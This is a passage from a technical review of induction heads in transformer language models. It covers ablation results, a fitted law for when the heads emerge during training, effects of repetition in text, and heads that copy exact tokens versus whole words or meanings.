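Later experiments on language models confirm that removing one head can be misleading. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* tested Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as deciding, after ten examples, whether four letters form a repeating pattern. Removing the head with the highest prefix-matching score had little effect, but removing three or more heads cut recall on the letter patterns by 75–77%.

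Additive heads can produce such a threshold. Suppose that without induction heads, a wrong token's logit is 5 higher than the right token's, and that three heads each add 3 to the right token's logit. With all three heads, the right token leads by 4. With one head removed it still leads by 1, and with two removed it trails by 2. Removing one head doesn't change the answer, even though that head supplied a third of the effect.

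General damage could also explain part of the collapse, since Llama began to produce broken outputs as more heads were removed. Qwen2.5-7B declined more smoothly in the same experiment. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) controls for such damage. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences, and left a 3-billion-parameter model only somewhat better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

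Removing progressively more heads and plotting the result is more informative. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) does this, starting with the heads that have the highest induction scores, and picks its random control heads from outside the top 300.

The result still depends on which heads are included in the set. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which carry a summary of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Some heads are both. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads harmed learning from examples little more than removing random heads did, as long as the top 2% of function-vector heads were kept. But in models with over 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on a measure of how much earlier text improves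 token prediction.

Heads that can replace one another on one task may behave differently on another. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) repeated a line of Shakespeare seven times and examined induction heads in a single layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another mostly to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. When they scrambled the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. Singh and colleagues' task couldn't reveal such differences because only one earlier character ever matched.

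*Looped* models run the same layers repeatedly, so a head's matrices may also serve a different purpose on each pass. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) therefore counts and removes each use of a head separately.

### Restating the predictions for sets of heads

A prediction about "the second-layer matrix" has to be restated for a group of heads, and how to combine them depends on the memory. For the output memory, we should add up what all the induction heads write, weighted by their attention, and test recall on the total. Key-query matrices can't be added this way, so the prediction for them is that, for every possible trigger, at least one induction head detects a mark that some previous-token head writes.

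Low recall in one head is then not evidence against the theory, because another head may store the missing pairs. The restated prediction is also easier to confirm by accident, since a few of the 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small might fit it by chance. Researchers should therefore select the heads by their behaviour before they inspect the weights.

Musat and colleagues used another method to find the important components of a five-layer model with one head per layer. They repeatedly cut the component whose removal increased the loss least, and stopped when any further removal would push the loss above a set limit. This handles redundancy better than removing each component separately from the full model, because once one of two interchangeable components is gone, the other becomes essential. The remaining circuit is sufficient for the task, but it may omit components that also contributed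 in the full model.

The learning order can still hold if it is stated in terms of operations rather than layer numbers. In a circuit in layers 2 and 3, the output could still form before the match, and the match before the previous-token head, although "the second layer learns before the first" would be wrong. In Singh and colleagues' model, the copying part progressed sooner than the rest of the circuit. The order can only apply to the first circuit that forms, because an induction head that develops later can use previous-token heads that already exist.

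The effects of the data also carry over to the individual operations of matching and copying. Singh and colleagues trained a single induction head while making other parts of the circuit behave ideally. Adding more kinds of characters slowed only the matching, and adding more labels slowed only the copying. This agrees with Bietti and colleagues' explanation of why models learn random triggers more slowly.

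Bietti and colleagues found that the model learns global bigrams first and that uniform output tokens improve generalization. Both findings concern the model's predictions, so they can be stated unchanged for models with more heads or layers. Learning times are less likely to carry over, because a model with spare heads learns the same task sooner than a model with one head per layer.

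## What holds when language models are trained on text

The theory's results on learning times are among the least likely to carry over to larger models, but researchers have measured timing best on natural text because they can score attention heads at saved checkpoints in a model of any size. To learn whether the matrices store the right pairs, and in what order, researchers would have to examine the weights throughout training, and few have done so.

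### A sudden change early in training

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads form abruptly, in the same short window in which a model becomes much better at using earlier text. According to Barez and colleagues, the window ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and the training loss had a small bump during it.

Later studies also found that induction heads form early in training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* found them at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in seven models from Pythia, a public family with many saved checkpoints. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and could identify two-thirds of the final induction heads within the first 0.3–2% of training.

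It is harder to say how abrupt the change is, because most public checkpoints are far apart. OLMoE's first checkpoint, for example, comes after 20 billion tokens. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) therefore retrained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps.

The shared timing doesn't prove that the heads cause the improvement. Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on it at that point. Fittschen and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they installed their handwritten circuit before training. After 30 million words of English, the median perplexity was 70.5 with the circuit and 88.4 without it. A model that was first trained on 100 million words of other English text reached 70.9. In a longer run, most of the advantage from that earlier training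 disappeared as the ordinary model formed its own induction heads.

The induction heads that form first do not always persist. In Xu's models, of all the heads that were induction heads either at formation or at the end of training, only about a third were induction heads at both points. Some early heads became *attention sinks*, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text, and stopped contributing. Others came to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and removing them still harmed copying. An explanation of how the first circuit forms may therefore describe different heads from those in the finished model.

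Fittschen and colleagues also trained their 12-layer language model three times from the same random starting weights, changing the embeddings, tokenizer and order of the data. No induction head appeared in the same place in all three runs, so the starting weights outside the embeddings did not determine where the heads formed. In Musat and colleagues' three-layer model, by contrast, the starting strengths of the attention patterns largely decided which circuit won.

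### A law for when the heads appear

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) asked whether the training settings alone predict when induction heads form. They trained GPT-2 models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, the smallest of which had two layers with eight heads each, on 1 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the *batch size* $B$, the number of sequences per update, from 4 to 512, and the context length $C$ from 4 to 2,048 tokens.

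At each checkpoint, they recorded the best prefix-matching score of any head. They then fitted three straight segments to the curve, one for the initial flat stretch, one for the rise and one for the plateau, and took the start of the rise as the point of emergence. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. For the rest, together with six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of training tokens before emergence was about

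$$N_{\text{tokens}} = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}.$$

With a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024, the three factors are about 574,000, 5.7 and 13.9, and their product is 46 million tokens. Each update uses 16,384 tokens, so the induction heads should start to form after about 2,800 updates.

The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was .986. In a stricter test, the law was fitted to 28 of the 35 models and used to predict the number of updates for the other seven. Across five such splits, the predictions explained 77% to 93% of the variation.

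Aoyama and colleagues also repeated six settings with three random seeds each. The table compares the law with the average results.

| Batch size | Context length | Updates, predicted | Updates, observed | Tokens, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
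| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The law predicts the overall trend but can be off by more than a third. Its exponents are also uncertain. When Aoyama and colleagues refitted it to these six settings, the exponent for batch size in the token formula fell from 0.63 to 0.53. They used the same peak learning rate throughout, whereas developers often raise it for larger batches, so some of the batch effect may come from keeping the rate fixed.

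Model size had no detectable effect. The estimated exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.13. The data are still consistent with an effect of up to a factor of 1.9 in either direction between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters. This range is surprisingly small, given that extra heads sped up learning in Singh and colleagues' two-layer network. Even the smallest GPT-2 here had eight heads per layer, so it may already have had more than it needed.

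The study by Fittschen and colleagues provides an independent check of the law. They trained a Llama-style model with rotary encoding, a smaller vocabulary and different web text, using batches of 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens. For this setup, the law predicts that induction heads form after 39 million tokens. They formed between about 15 and 30 million words, or 21 to 42 million tokens, a range that includes the prediction.

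The law fits OLMo 1B less well. The model trains on about 2.1 million tokens per update, and at that batch size the law predicts that induction heads emerge before 1 billion tokens for any context length above 1,000. Xu dates the model's induction circuit to the checkpoint at 23 billion tokens, although there are earlier checkpoints at 2 and 10 billion. The two studies define emergence differently. Xu counts heads that attend to the right position at least 50 times as strongly as to the average other position, while Aoyama and colleagues look for the start of the rise. Still, a difference of more than twentyfold suggests that the law may not hold for every model and dataset.

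### Context length in the toy model and in text

In the toy model from *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, training time grows with the square of the number of pairs in the context, so training should take about 1,000 times as long if the context is 32 times as long. But in the language models of Aoyama and colleagues, the same 32-fold increase, from 64 to 2,048 tokens, cut the number of updates to a seventh at a batch size of 16.

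These results are compatible because lengthening the context changes different things in the two settings. The toy model is graded on one prediction per sequence, however long the sequence is. Each item also appears with its label only once before the query, so a longer context adds only distractors. A language model is graded on its prediction at every position, and longer texts contain more repetition.

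In the web text Aoyama and colleagues used, about 1.2% of tokens complete a repeated pair in sequences of 64 tokens, compared with about 6.3% in sequences of 1,024. That is 0.8 repeated pairs per short sequence and 65 per long one, so a batch of 16 long sequences contains about 80 times as many chances to learn copying as a batch of 16 short ones.

The toy theory also assumes that every step uses the average gradient over all possible data, so it leaves out the gain in gradient accuracy that a real model can get from seeing more tokens per update. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a gradient that shrinks like $1/N^2$ need not slow training by a factor of $N^2$.

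If we count repeated pairs instead of updates, the two results agree in direction. At a batch size of 16, the language models were trained on about 250,000 repeated pairs before induction heads emerged with a context of 64, and about 3.3 million, or 13 times as many, with a context of 1,024. This count is crude because it includes common phrases such as "of the", which a model can predict without using the earlier occurrence. But it suggests that finding the right match gets harder in longer contexts, and that natural text more than offsets this by supplying more repeats per update.

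The compensation may weaken as contexts get longer. Increasing the context from 64 to 256 tokens cut the number of updates by 67%, and increasing it from 256 to 1,024 cut the number by 52%. Doubling the context again, to 2,048, cut the number by only 11%, where the law predicts 35%, though the checkpoints are too far apart to measure this last step well. In another set of runs, with a batch size of 128, the longest contexts may have delayed emergence. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the benefits of more tokens and more repetition level off while retrieval keeps getting harder. They also cite Zucchet and colleagues (2025), who found that longer contexts delay learning in an artificial recall task.

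A fair test of the toy bound would separate these effects. Researchers could insert one repeated pair of otherwise unrelated tokens into natural text, compute the loss only where the pair recurs, and lengthen the text around it. Every batch would then contain the same number of predictions that count toward the loss. If the number of updates still grew roughly with the square of the context length, the bound would carry over. Conversely, they could give the toy model a loss at every position and a realistic rate of repetition, and see whether longer contexts begin to help.

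### Repetition in natural text

Bietti and colleagues found that their model learns more slowly when triggers are few or rare. The nearest equivalent in natural text is how often pairs of tokens repeat. Aoyama and colleagues split this into two quantities. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. *Reliability* is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by a token that also followed them before. In the sequence "a b c d e f a b e f", four of the ten tokens are repeats, so frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, the second "a" and the second "e", are followed by the same token as before, so reliability is 0.5.

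One experiment tested the effect of repetition in real text by cutting the text into 64-token pieces and varying the share of pieces that contained a repeated pair. With a share of 30%, induction heads didn't form. Above that, a higher share produced a steeper rise and stronger heads. It may well have made the rise begin earlier too, but the evidence is inconclusive (correlation −0.64, p = 0.12). Repetition therefore affects whether the heads form and how strong they become, which partly supports the result from the trigger task.

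For finer control, they generated sequences from the bigram statistics of web text and set frequency and reliability directly. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Their fitted boundary, where the best head is predicted to reach a prefix-matching score of 0.5, is

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

At a frequency of 10%, this requires a reliability of 37%. At 1%, it requires 89%.

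Real text falls well below this boundary. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, 64-token sequences have a frequency of 17% and a reliability of 7%, whereas the formula requires a reliability of 30% at that frequency. Yet models with a 64-token context did form induction heads on this text. The artificial sequences had the chosen rates only in their second half, where repeats are naturally more common, so the comparable frequency in real text may be higher than 17%. Even at 35%, though, the formula would require a reliability of 23%.

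A likely explanation is that the artificial data gave every token the same chance of repeating its successor. In real text, "the" can precede almost anything, while part of an unusual name is nearly always followed by the rest of it. Copying the earlier successor can therefore be unreliable on average but correct almost every time for some tokens. The reliability of copying also varies by token in the trigger task.

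Aoyama and colleagues also generated data from fully artificial transition tables. When frequency was 10% and reliability 30%, induction heads formed only if a few tokens were much more common than the rest, as in natural language, and tokens fell into categories whose members had similar successors. With much more repetition, neither property mattered. This experiment doesn't test Bietti and colleagues' finding that uniformly drawn output tokens improve generalization, because it concerns the distribution of all tokens and whether induction heads form. No study of models trained on text appears to have tested that finding directly.

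### Global bigrams first

The finding that models learn global bigrams before they form an induction head holds on natural text. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) followed a two-layer attention-only language model through training. By about step 900, its predictions were close to the bigram statistics of the training text, with a cross-entropy 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. Over the next 5,600 steps, it learned common sequences of three and four tokens, and the induction circuit formed after that.

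The trigger task has no equivalent of the middle stage, because only single characters determine what comes next. On real text, a model can improve for a long time by memorizing phrases before it needs to copy from context.

Musat and colleagues give a reason why memorization might also delay copying. By their theorem, it leaves the induction circuit with only a fraction

$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\, f_v$$

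of its gradient, where $f_r$ is the share of rare tokens and $f_v$ the share of common tokens whose successor differs from the memorized one. If $f_r = 0.1$ and $f_v = 0.05$, the fraction is 0.145, or about a seventh.

Frequent repetition within a sequence counteracts this. Musat and colleagues prove that if the relevant pair occurs $b$ times among many distractors, the induction circuit's gradient is about $b$ times as large. If both results apply together, three occurrences would raise the fraction in the example from 0.145 to 0.435.

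The suppression is probably weaker in natural text than in this example. The theorem assumes that the memorized prediction is almost certain, but most words have many plausible successors. If a token's most common successor is right only 20% of the time, $f_v$ is 0.8, and with $f_r = 0.1$ the fraction becomes 0.82. Musat and colleagues' rare tokens also never appear twice in training, while a language model's tokenizer splits unfamiliar words into pieces that the model has seen many times. Almost no token would then count as rare, so $f_r$ would be near zero and the fraction would be close to $f_v$.

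The learning curves show that language models learn bigrams before the induction circuit forms, but not that bigrams delay it. The circuit might form later only because it needs several matrices to work together. Edelman and colleagues asked whether simple solutions speed up or slow down the learning of more complex ones, and left the question open for natural language. One test would be to add fixed bigram logits to a language model's output from the first training step. If Musat and colleagues' explanation applies, the induction heads should then form later, because memorized predictions would reduce their gradient from the start.

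### Early weights as sums of corpus associations

Bietti and colleagues' central claim is that training turns weight matrices into sums of associations. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) derive a version of this for natural text with all the weights training together. They analyze an attention-only transformer that starts from very small random weights, and approximate each matrix by the largest term in its early gradient updates.

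Three statistics of the training text determine these terms:

- The *bigram mapping* records which tokens directly follow which. For tokens $i$ and $j$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, its entry is $P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - P(i)/|V|$.
- The *interchangeability mapping* links tokens that tend to follow the same words. In simple children's stories, "happy" is linked to "sad" and "excited".
- The *context mapping* links a token to words that tend to appear anywhere before it, as "fish" is linked to "pond" and "lake".

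The first of these is what the associative-memory theory predicts for a single matrix after one gradient step from uniform predictions.

The other matrices combine these statistics. Write $x$ for the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. After more than a few steps, the leading terms are roughly as follows:

| Matrix | Statistics it combines | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Bigrams | $x$ |
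| Value | Context and bigrams | $x^2/2$ |
| Key-query | Interchangeability and context, compared with the tokens that came next | $x^4/8$ |

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this kind on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual weights never fell below 0.998 in 100 epochs. At ten times that rate, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100.

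The agreement lasts far longer than the theorem guarantees. For a three-layer model with sequences of 200 words, the theorem's condition covers only about five steps at the lower learning rate. But the model was still at an early stage of learning. At the higher rate, its loss fell from 8.00, the value for guessing evenly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, a perplexity of about 210. The results support the formula for the early weights but provide little evidence about a model that predicts text well.

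Im and colleagues then examined Pythia-1.4B, which has feed-forward layers and many heads per layer. They couldn't compare its matrices with the formulas directly, so they compared the associations between tokens in the model with those the formulas predict. Early in training, the two matched very strongly in nearly every layer. As training continued towards step 512, the model's associations diverged from the predicted ones, starting in the earlier layers.

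This drift starts shortly before induction heads appear in Pythia models, at around step 1,000. The closed-form weights therefore describe the model before the induction circuit forms. They can't describe the circuit itself, because the theorem gives every layer the same leading terms, while an induction circuit needs one layer to attend to the previous token and a later layer to match the current token to an earlier occurrence. The theorem's model also keeps several of the old simplifications. Its token vectors are fixed and exactly orthogonal, with one dimension per word, and each layer has one head with a merged key-query matrix.

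Fittschen and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence about the weights of the finished circuit. In the target memory of Bietti and colleagues, the induction head compares the current token's embedding with a remapped copy of it. In the 127-million-parameter language model, about half of one induction head's query came through the first feed-forward layer, and another 18% came through a first-layer head that copies the current token. Its key came mainly through two previous-token heads. The match has the same purpose as in the theory, but a test of memory recall would have to use these processed vectors instead of raw embeddings.

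The same study suggests that the match is more like a general rule than a list of token pairs. Fittschen and colleagues took models already trained on text and replaced their embeddings, output layer and tokenizer before training them again. This should have made a list of pairs for the old token vectors useless, but the induction heads recovered in almost the same places, well before a new model formed any. The new embeddings could have adapted to an old list, so this isn't conclusive, but the handwritten circuit contains no list and helped just as much.

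### Whether the parts form in the same order

In the simplified model, the output memory forms first, then the match, and then the previous-token memory. No published study appears to have checked this order matrix by matrix in a language model.

Attention scores seem to show a different order, but this doesn't contradict the theory, because an induction head can't attend to the right place until a previous-token head has marked it. *Stagewise development in neural networks*, which summarizes the same experiments, reports that in the two-layer language model the previous-token scores rose in the third stage of training and the induction circuit was complete only in the fourth.

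For example, suppose the second layer has already stored a match of strength 10, while the first layer still attends evenly to all earlier positions. If the trigger first occurs at position 100, position 101 carries only 1/101 of the trigger's mark, so the matching score at position 101 is about 0.1. The second-layer head's attention would look untrained even though the match is already stored. Once the previous-token head sharpened, both scores would rise, and the previous-token head would appear to have formed first.

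Evidence from the weights is more helpful but still indirect. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* found that the heads that later became previous-token and induction heads began to read from and write to a shared part of the residual stream in the second stage, before most of the change in their attention patterns. We would expect this if the match starts to form early. However, the measure doesn't test for particular stored pairs, and some first-layer heads were already attending more to the previous token in that stage.

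Im and colleagues' growth rates support the first part of the order. While $x$ is small, the output matrix grows in proportion to $x$ and the key-query matrices only in proportion to $x^4$. These rates are the same in every layer, so we can't use them to determine whether the match or the previous-token pattern forms first.

In natural text, the previous-token head may form sooner than in the toy tasks because it also helps predict common three-token phrases, which the two-layer language model learned before its induction circuit. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model only on sequences of brackets and found that it had a previous-token head but no induction heads. When they then trained this model on English, its induction heads appeared no earlier than in a model without the bracket training, so a single previous-token head was not enough to speed up their formation.

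Their transplants of heads from the English-trained model gave a different result. They copied its whole first layer into a random network together with a few later heads, trained the network on 30 million words, and measured how much of the full model's advantage it kept:

| Heads copied with the first layer | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Six random heads | 37% |
| Four induction heads | 39% |
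| Two previous-token heads | 64% |
| Both previous-token and induction heads | 79% |

The previous-token heads helped much more than the induction heads, which did hardly better than random ones. A possible explanation from the toy theory is that the model learns the match slowly because an untrained first layer spreads each token's mark over many positions, and a ready-made previous-token head removes this obstacle. But the experiment measured only the model's predictions, so it doesn't show which part would have formed first without ready-made heads.

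Researchers could directly test whether matching or previous-token attention forms first by using closely spaced checkpoints of a language model. At each checkpoint, they would force an early head to attend only to the previous token, then check whether a later head finds the right match. If the later head succeeds before any head attends to the previous token unaided, matching formed first, as in the simplified model. If it succeeds only afterwards, the order is different in natural text.

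## Fuzzy and semantic copying

The induction head of the theory needs an exact repeat. Language models can also continue a pattern whose second half only resembles the first, and they can repeat a passage in other words or in another language. Researchers have applied the word "induction" to several of these abilities, which make different demands on the circuit:

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
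| Matching a similar token | After a text with "glad to", the model reads "happy" and predicts "to" |
| Copying a word of several tokens as a unit | A head retrieves the whole of "windowpane" when the model is about to write only its first token, "window" |
| Copying a meaning into another form or language | After a list of French words that includes "chiens", the model writes "dogs" in the matching place of an English list |
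| Attending to neighbours of the match | After "a b c d", the model reads "a" again, and a head attends mainly to "b" but also a little to "c" |

The simplified model can produce only the attention to neighbours, and only in part.

### Translation and pattern-matching heads

Olsson and colleagues described heads in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters that do more than copy exact repeats. One, in layer 7, helps to translate between English, French and German. Given the same passage in several languages, it attends to the earlier word whose meaning should come next. Its attention jumps forwards and backwards wherever the languages order their words differently.

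Another head matches patterns. Olsson and colleagues generated lines of text from four templates and ended each line with a number that identified its template. After "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line "April fish", which also names a month and then an animal, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions, compared with about 25% if the attention had been spread evenly over the labels of earlier lines.

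Both heads also pass the usual test on repeated random tokens. The pattern-matching head scored 0.94 on prefix matching and 0.69 on copying. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads look for "something like a", find what followed it, and predict "something like b". Exact copying would then be a special case of this. They also suggest that a head might copy exactly when its input is raw token embeddings, and more abstractly when its input comes from earlier layers that have already placed a word close to its translation.

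They couldn't reverse-engineer these heads and picked the examples by hand, so they present the examples only as evidence that induction heads could do more than copy. The examples do raise the question of whether the theory's memory for pairs of vectors can match items that are similar but not identical.

### Why orthogonal embeddings allow no partial match

In the simplified model, the induction head's key-query matrix pairs each trigger's embedding with its own remapped copy. Suppose that the current token is "happy" and an earlier position carries the mark for "preceded by glad". With orthogonal embeddings, the matching score is

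$$w_E(\text{happy})^\top \left(\sum_k w_E(k)\, w_1(k)^\top\right) w_1(\text{glad}) = 0.$$

The term for "happy" responds only to the query and the term for "glad" only to the key, so the score is zero. The score would also be zero for "table", because this model treats two tokens as either identical or unrelated.

The matrix could store "happy" with "glad" as an extra pair, since a memory for pairs can link any two vectors, but the trigger task doesn't reward this. Even if the training data did reward it, the model would have to learn every pair of synonyms separately. Learning that "glad" matches "happy" wouldn't help it match "big" with "large".

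The output matrix has the same limits. It links each token to its own output vector, so attending to "window" raises the logit of "window" and of nothing else. The head can still reproduce "windowpane" by finding a new match for each of its three tokens. It can't do this for a translation, because a word and its translation may have different numbers of tokens: the French for "potatoes" may take four and the English two. And attending to "chiens" adds nothing to the logit of "dogs" if their output vectors are orthogonal.

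### How much attention a similar token gets

Trained embeddings overlap, so partial matches become possible. Suppose that a head follows the general rule for matching described earlier, in which the score is the match strength times the cosine similarity $s$ of the two tokens. With a strength of 10 and 100 unrelated positions that each score zero, one position that follows a similar token gets the share

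$$\frac{e^{10s}}{e^{10s} + 100}.$$

An exact match elsewhere in the context would add $e^{10}$, about 22,000, to the denominator.

| Cosine with the current token | Attention to the similar token's position | Attention to an exact match, if there is also one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99.5% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 99.5% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 98% |
| 0.84 | 98% | 83% |

A synonym with a cosine similarity of 0.6 gets 80% of the attention when there is no closer match, but about 2% when the same word has occurred before. The same head can therefore copy exactly when the context contains an exact repeat and loosely otherwise. This agrees with the finding that the translation and pattern-matching heads also copy random sequences.

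However, 0.6 is probably too high for most synonyms at the input. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) measured input embeddings in a model with about 1 billion parameters. The tokens for "National" with and without a leading space had a cosine of 0.84, but a token had on average only about four neighbours above a threshold of 0.3. In some models, unrelated tokens also have an average cosine above zero. In GPT-2 small it is 0.27, so a synonym at 0.6 would lead by only 0.33, and its share would drop from 80% to about 21%. Raw embeddings can therefore explain why a head ignores a change of spacing or capitals better than why it recognizes a synonym. To recognize synonyms, the head would probably have to read vectors that earlier layers have processed.

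### The key-query matrix decides what counts as similar

The cosine alone doesn't determine the attention score, because the key-query matrix can weight some directions more than others. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.6 have a shared part, which points the same way in both, and a distinguishing part, which points in opposite directions. The shared part contributes 0.8 to their inner product and the distinguishing part contributes −0.2. In the inner product of either vector with itself, the contributions are 0.8 and 0.2.

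The table shows four ways a matrix could weigh these parts, assuming that remapping preserves inner products, as a random matrix roughly does.

| Key-query matrix | Weights on the shared and distinguishing parts | Score of an exact match | Score of the synonym | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule (plain inner product) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sum of outer products for the two tokens | 1.6 and 0.4 | 1.36 | 1.2 | 0.88 |
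| Exact matching | 0.625 and 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching by the shared part alone | 1 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The sum of outer products blurs the distinction further than the embeddings do. An exact match activates its own stored pair with strength 1 and the synonym's pair with strength $s^2$, while the synonym activates both pairs with strength $s$. The relative score is

$$\frac{2s}{1+s^2},$$

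or 0.88 for $s = 0.6$. If we set the strength so that an exact match scores 10, a synonym scores 8.8, and the exact match gets only 76% of the attention when both are present, compared with 98% under the general rule.

Gradient descent wouldn't necessarily stop at equal weights. If confusing the two words caused errors, it would strengthen the part that distinguishes them until the head matched exactly. Fittschen and colleagues did something similar in their handwritten circuit, removing the component that all tokens share so that the heads would match only a token's identity. Trained embeddings therefore make fuzzy matching possible, but whether a head matches loosely depends on whether doing so lowers the loss on its training data.

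Even perfect fuzzy matching explains only where the head attends. When "happy" matches "glad" and the head copies "to", the copied token is correct, but in translation the correct token differs from the one the head attends to. Suppose the head correctly attends to "chiens" when the next word should be "dogs", and their output vectors have a cosine of 0.6. If copying raises the logit of "chiens" by 10, it raises that of "dogs" by only 6. The French word would still lead by 4 unless another part of the model shifted the logits toward English.

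### Heads that copy whole words

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that language models use partly separate heads to copy exact tokens and whole words. The paper calls the heads that copy exact tokens *token induction heads*, and these are the induction heads of the earlier sections. It calls the heads that copy whole words *concept induction heads*. The models studied were Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

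To find concept heads, they looked for heads that pass on more than the next token. The test uses a prompt in which some random tokens precede a word such as "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". After a line break come the same random tokens, followed by "w". The test then has three steps:

1. Run the model on this prompt and record the output of one head at the last random token, just before the second "w".
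2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, in which different random tokens replace everything before the line break, so that there is nothing to copy.
3. Insert the recorded output at the same place in the corrupted run, and measure how much it raises the probability of "ax" after "w".

Replacing one run's activations with another's is called *patching*. The head's output enters one step before "w", so a head that only copied the next token could raise the probability of "w" but would not be expected to raise that of "ax". The head's *concept copying score* is the increase averaged over 1,024 names and other entities. The *token copying score* uses the same procedure with random tokens in place of the word, and measures the increase in the probability of the next token.

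A head might also pass this test by carrying a list of several arbitrary tokens. Feucht and colleagues checked for this by measuring the effect on the second of several random tokens. In every model, the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words.

Individual heads have small effects. In Llama-2-7b, the head with the highest concept copying score raised the probability of the word's second token by 0.0011, about ten times as much as the second-highest head. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but they don't show that any one head can copy a word by itself.

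The two kinds of heads also attend to different tokens. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", whose tokens are "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane". Earlier research found that models tend to collect information about a word at its last token, so a head would have to attend there to get information about the whole word. Across the heads of Llama-2-7b, the token copying score correlated at .63 with attention to the next token, and the concept copying score correlated at .44 with attention to the end of the next word. Attention therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in token copying and 19% in concept copying.

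Few heads score highly on both kinds of copying, and across all heads the two scores are either negatively correlated or uncorrelated. Some heads do both, such as one of the strongest token heads in Llama-2-7b, which also attends to "ane". Olsson and colleagues' translation head may be another. It attends to the next token on random sequences but contributes little to copying it directly, and it helps with meaning. Feucht and colleagues' strongest concept heads mostly score low on next-token attention, so the two groups of researchers probably didn't find exactly the same kind of head.

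### What happens when each kind is removed

Removing heads gives stronger evidence that the two kinds have different functions. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and then a parallel list with the last entry missing. Depending on the task, the second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalized versions or exact copies of the words in the first. In one version, both lists contained random tokens. They used 1,024 prompts per task and replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages on unrelated text.

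| Heads removed from Llama-2-7b | Translations, synonyms and antonyms | Copies of random tokens | Copies of English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept heads | Accuracy falls | Little change | Accuracy stays high |
| Token heads | Little change | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy stays high |

A model can still copy English words after either removal because it has two ways to do it. The synonym result is weaker evidence than the translation result because the intact model was already poor at synonyms.

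Word length could have explained part of the pattern, since translation often involves words of several tokens, so Feucht and colleagues repeated the experiment with words of fixed length. For single-token words, removing concept heads hurt translation less, but the difference between translation and exact copying remained. Token heads may be able to help with the translation of single-token words.

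Feucht and colleagues also asked the models to repeat whole sentences. With 32 token heads removed, about 3% of its heads, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase, writing "comments on" for "comments to" and moving phrases around while mostly keeping the meaning. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop in an equivalent, more compact form. The researchers chose to remove 32 heads because that was enough to disturb exact copying without stopping it. The examples are only illustrations, but the theory gives no reason to expect this kind of failure. In the simplified model, a damaged induction head leaves only the global bigrams, which carry no information about the earlier sentence.

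The separation is cleaner in some models than in others. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also hurt the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms, and with 32 heads removed, its paraphrases lost much of the original meaning. Pythia could still copy English words. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but point out that Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, against at least 2 trillion for the others. The two kinds of heads may separate late in training. Pythia alone can't establish this, since it also differs from the others in its data and design.

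The Pythia result matters because much of the evidence about how induction heads form comes from small models with short training. If the two routes separate late in training, those models may never reach that point.

### Meaning and task in separate heads

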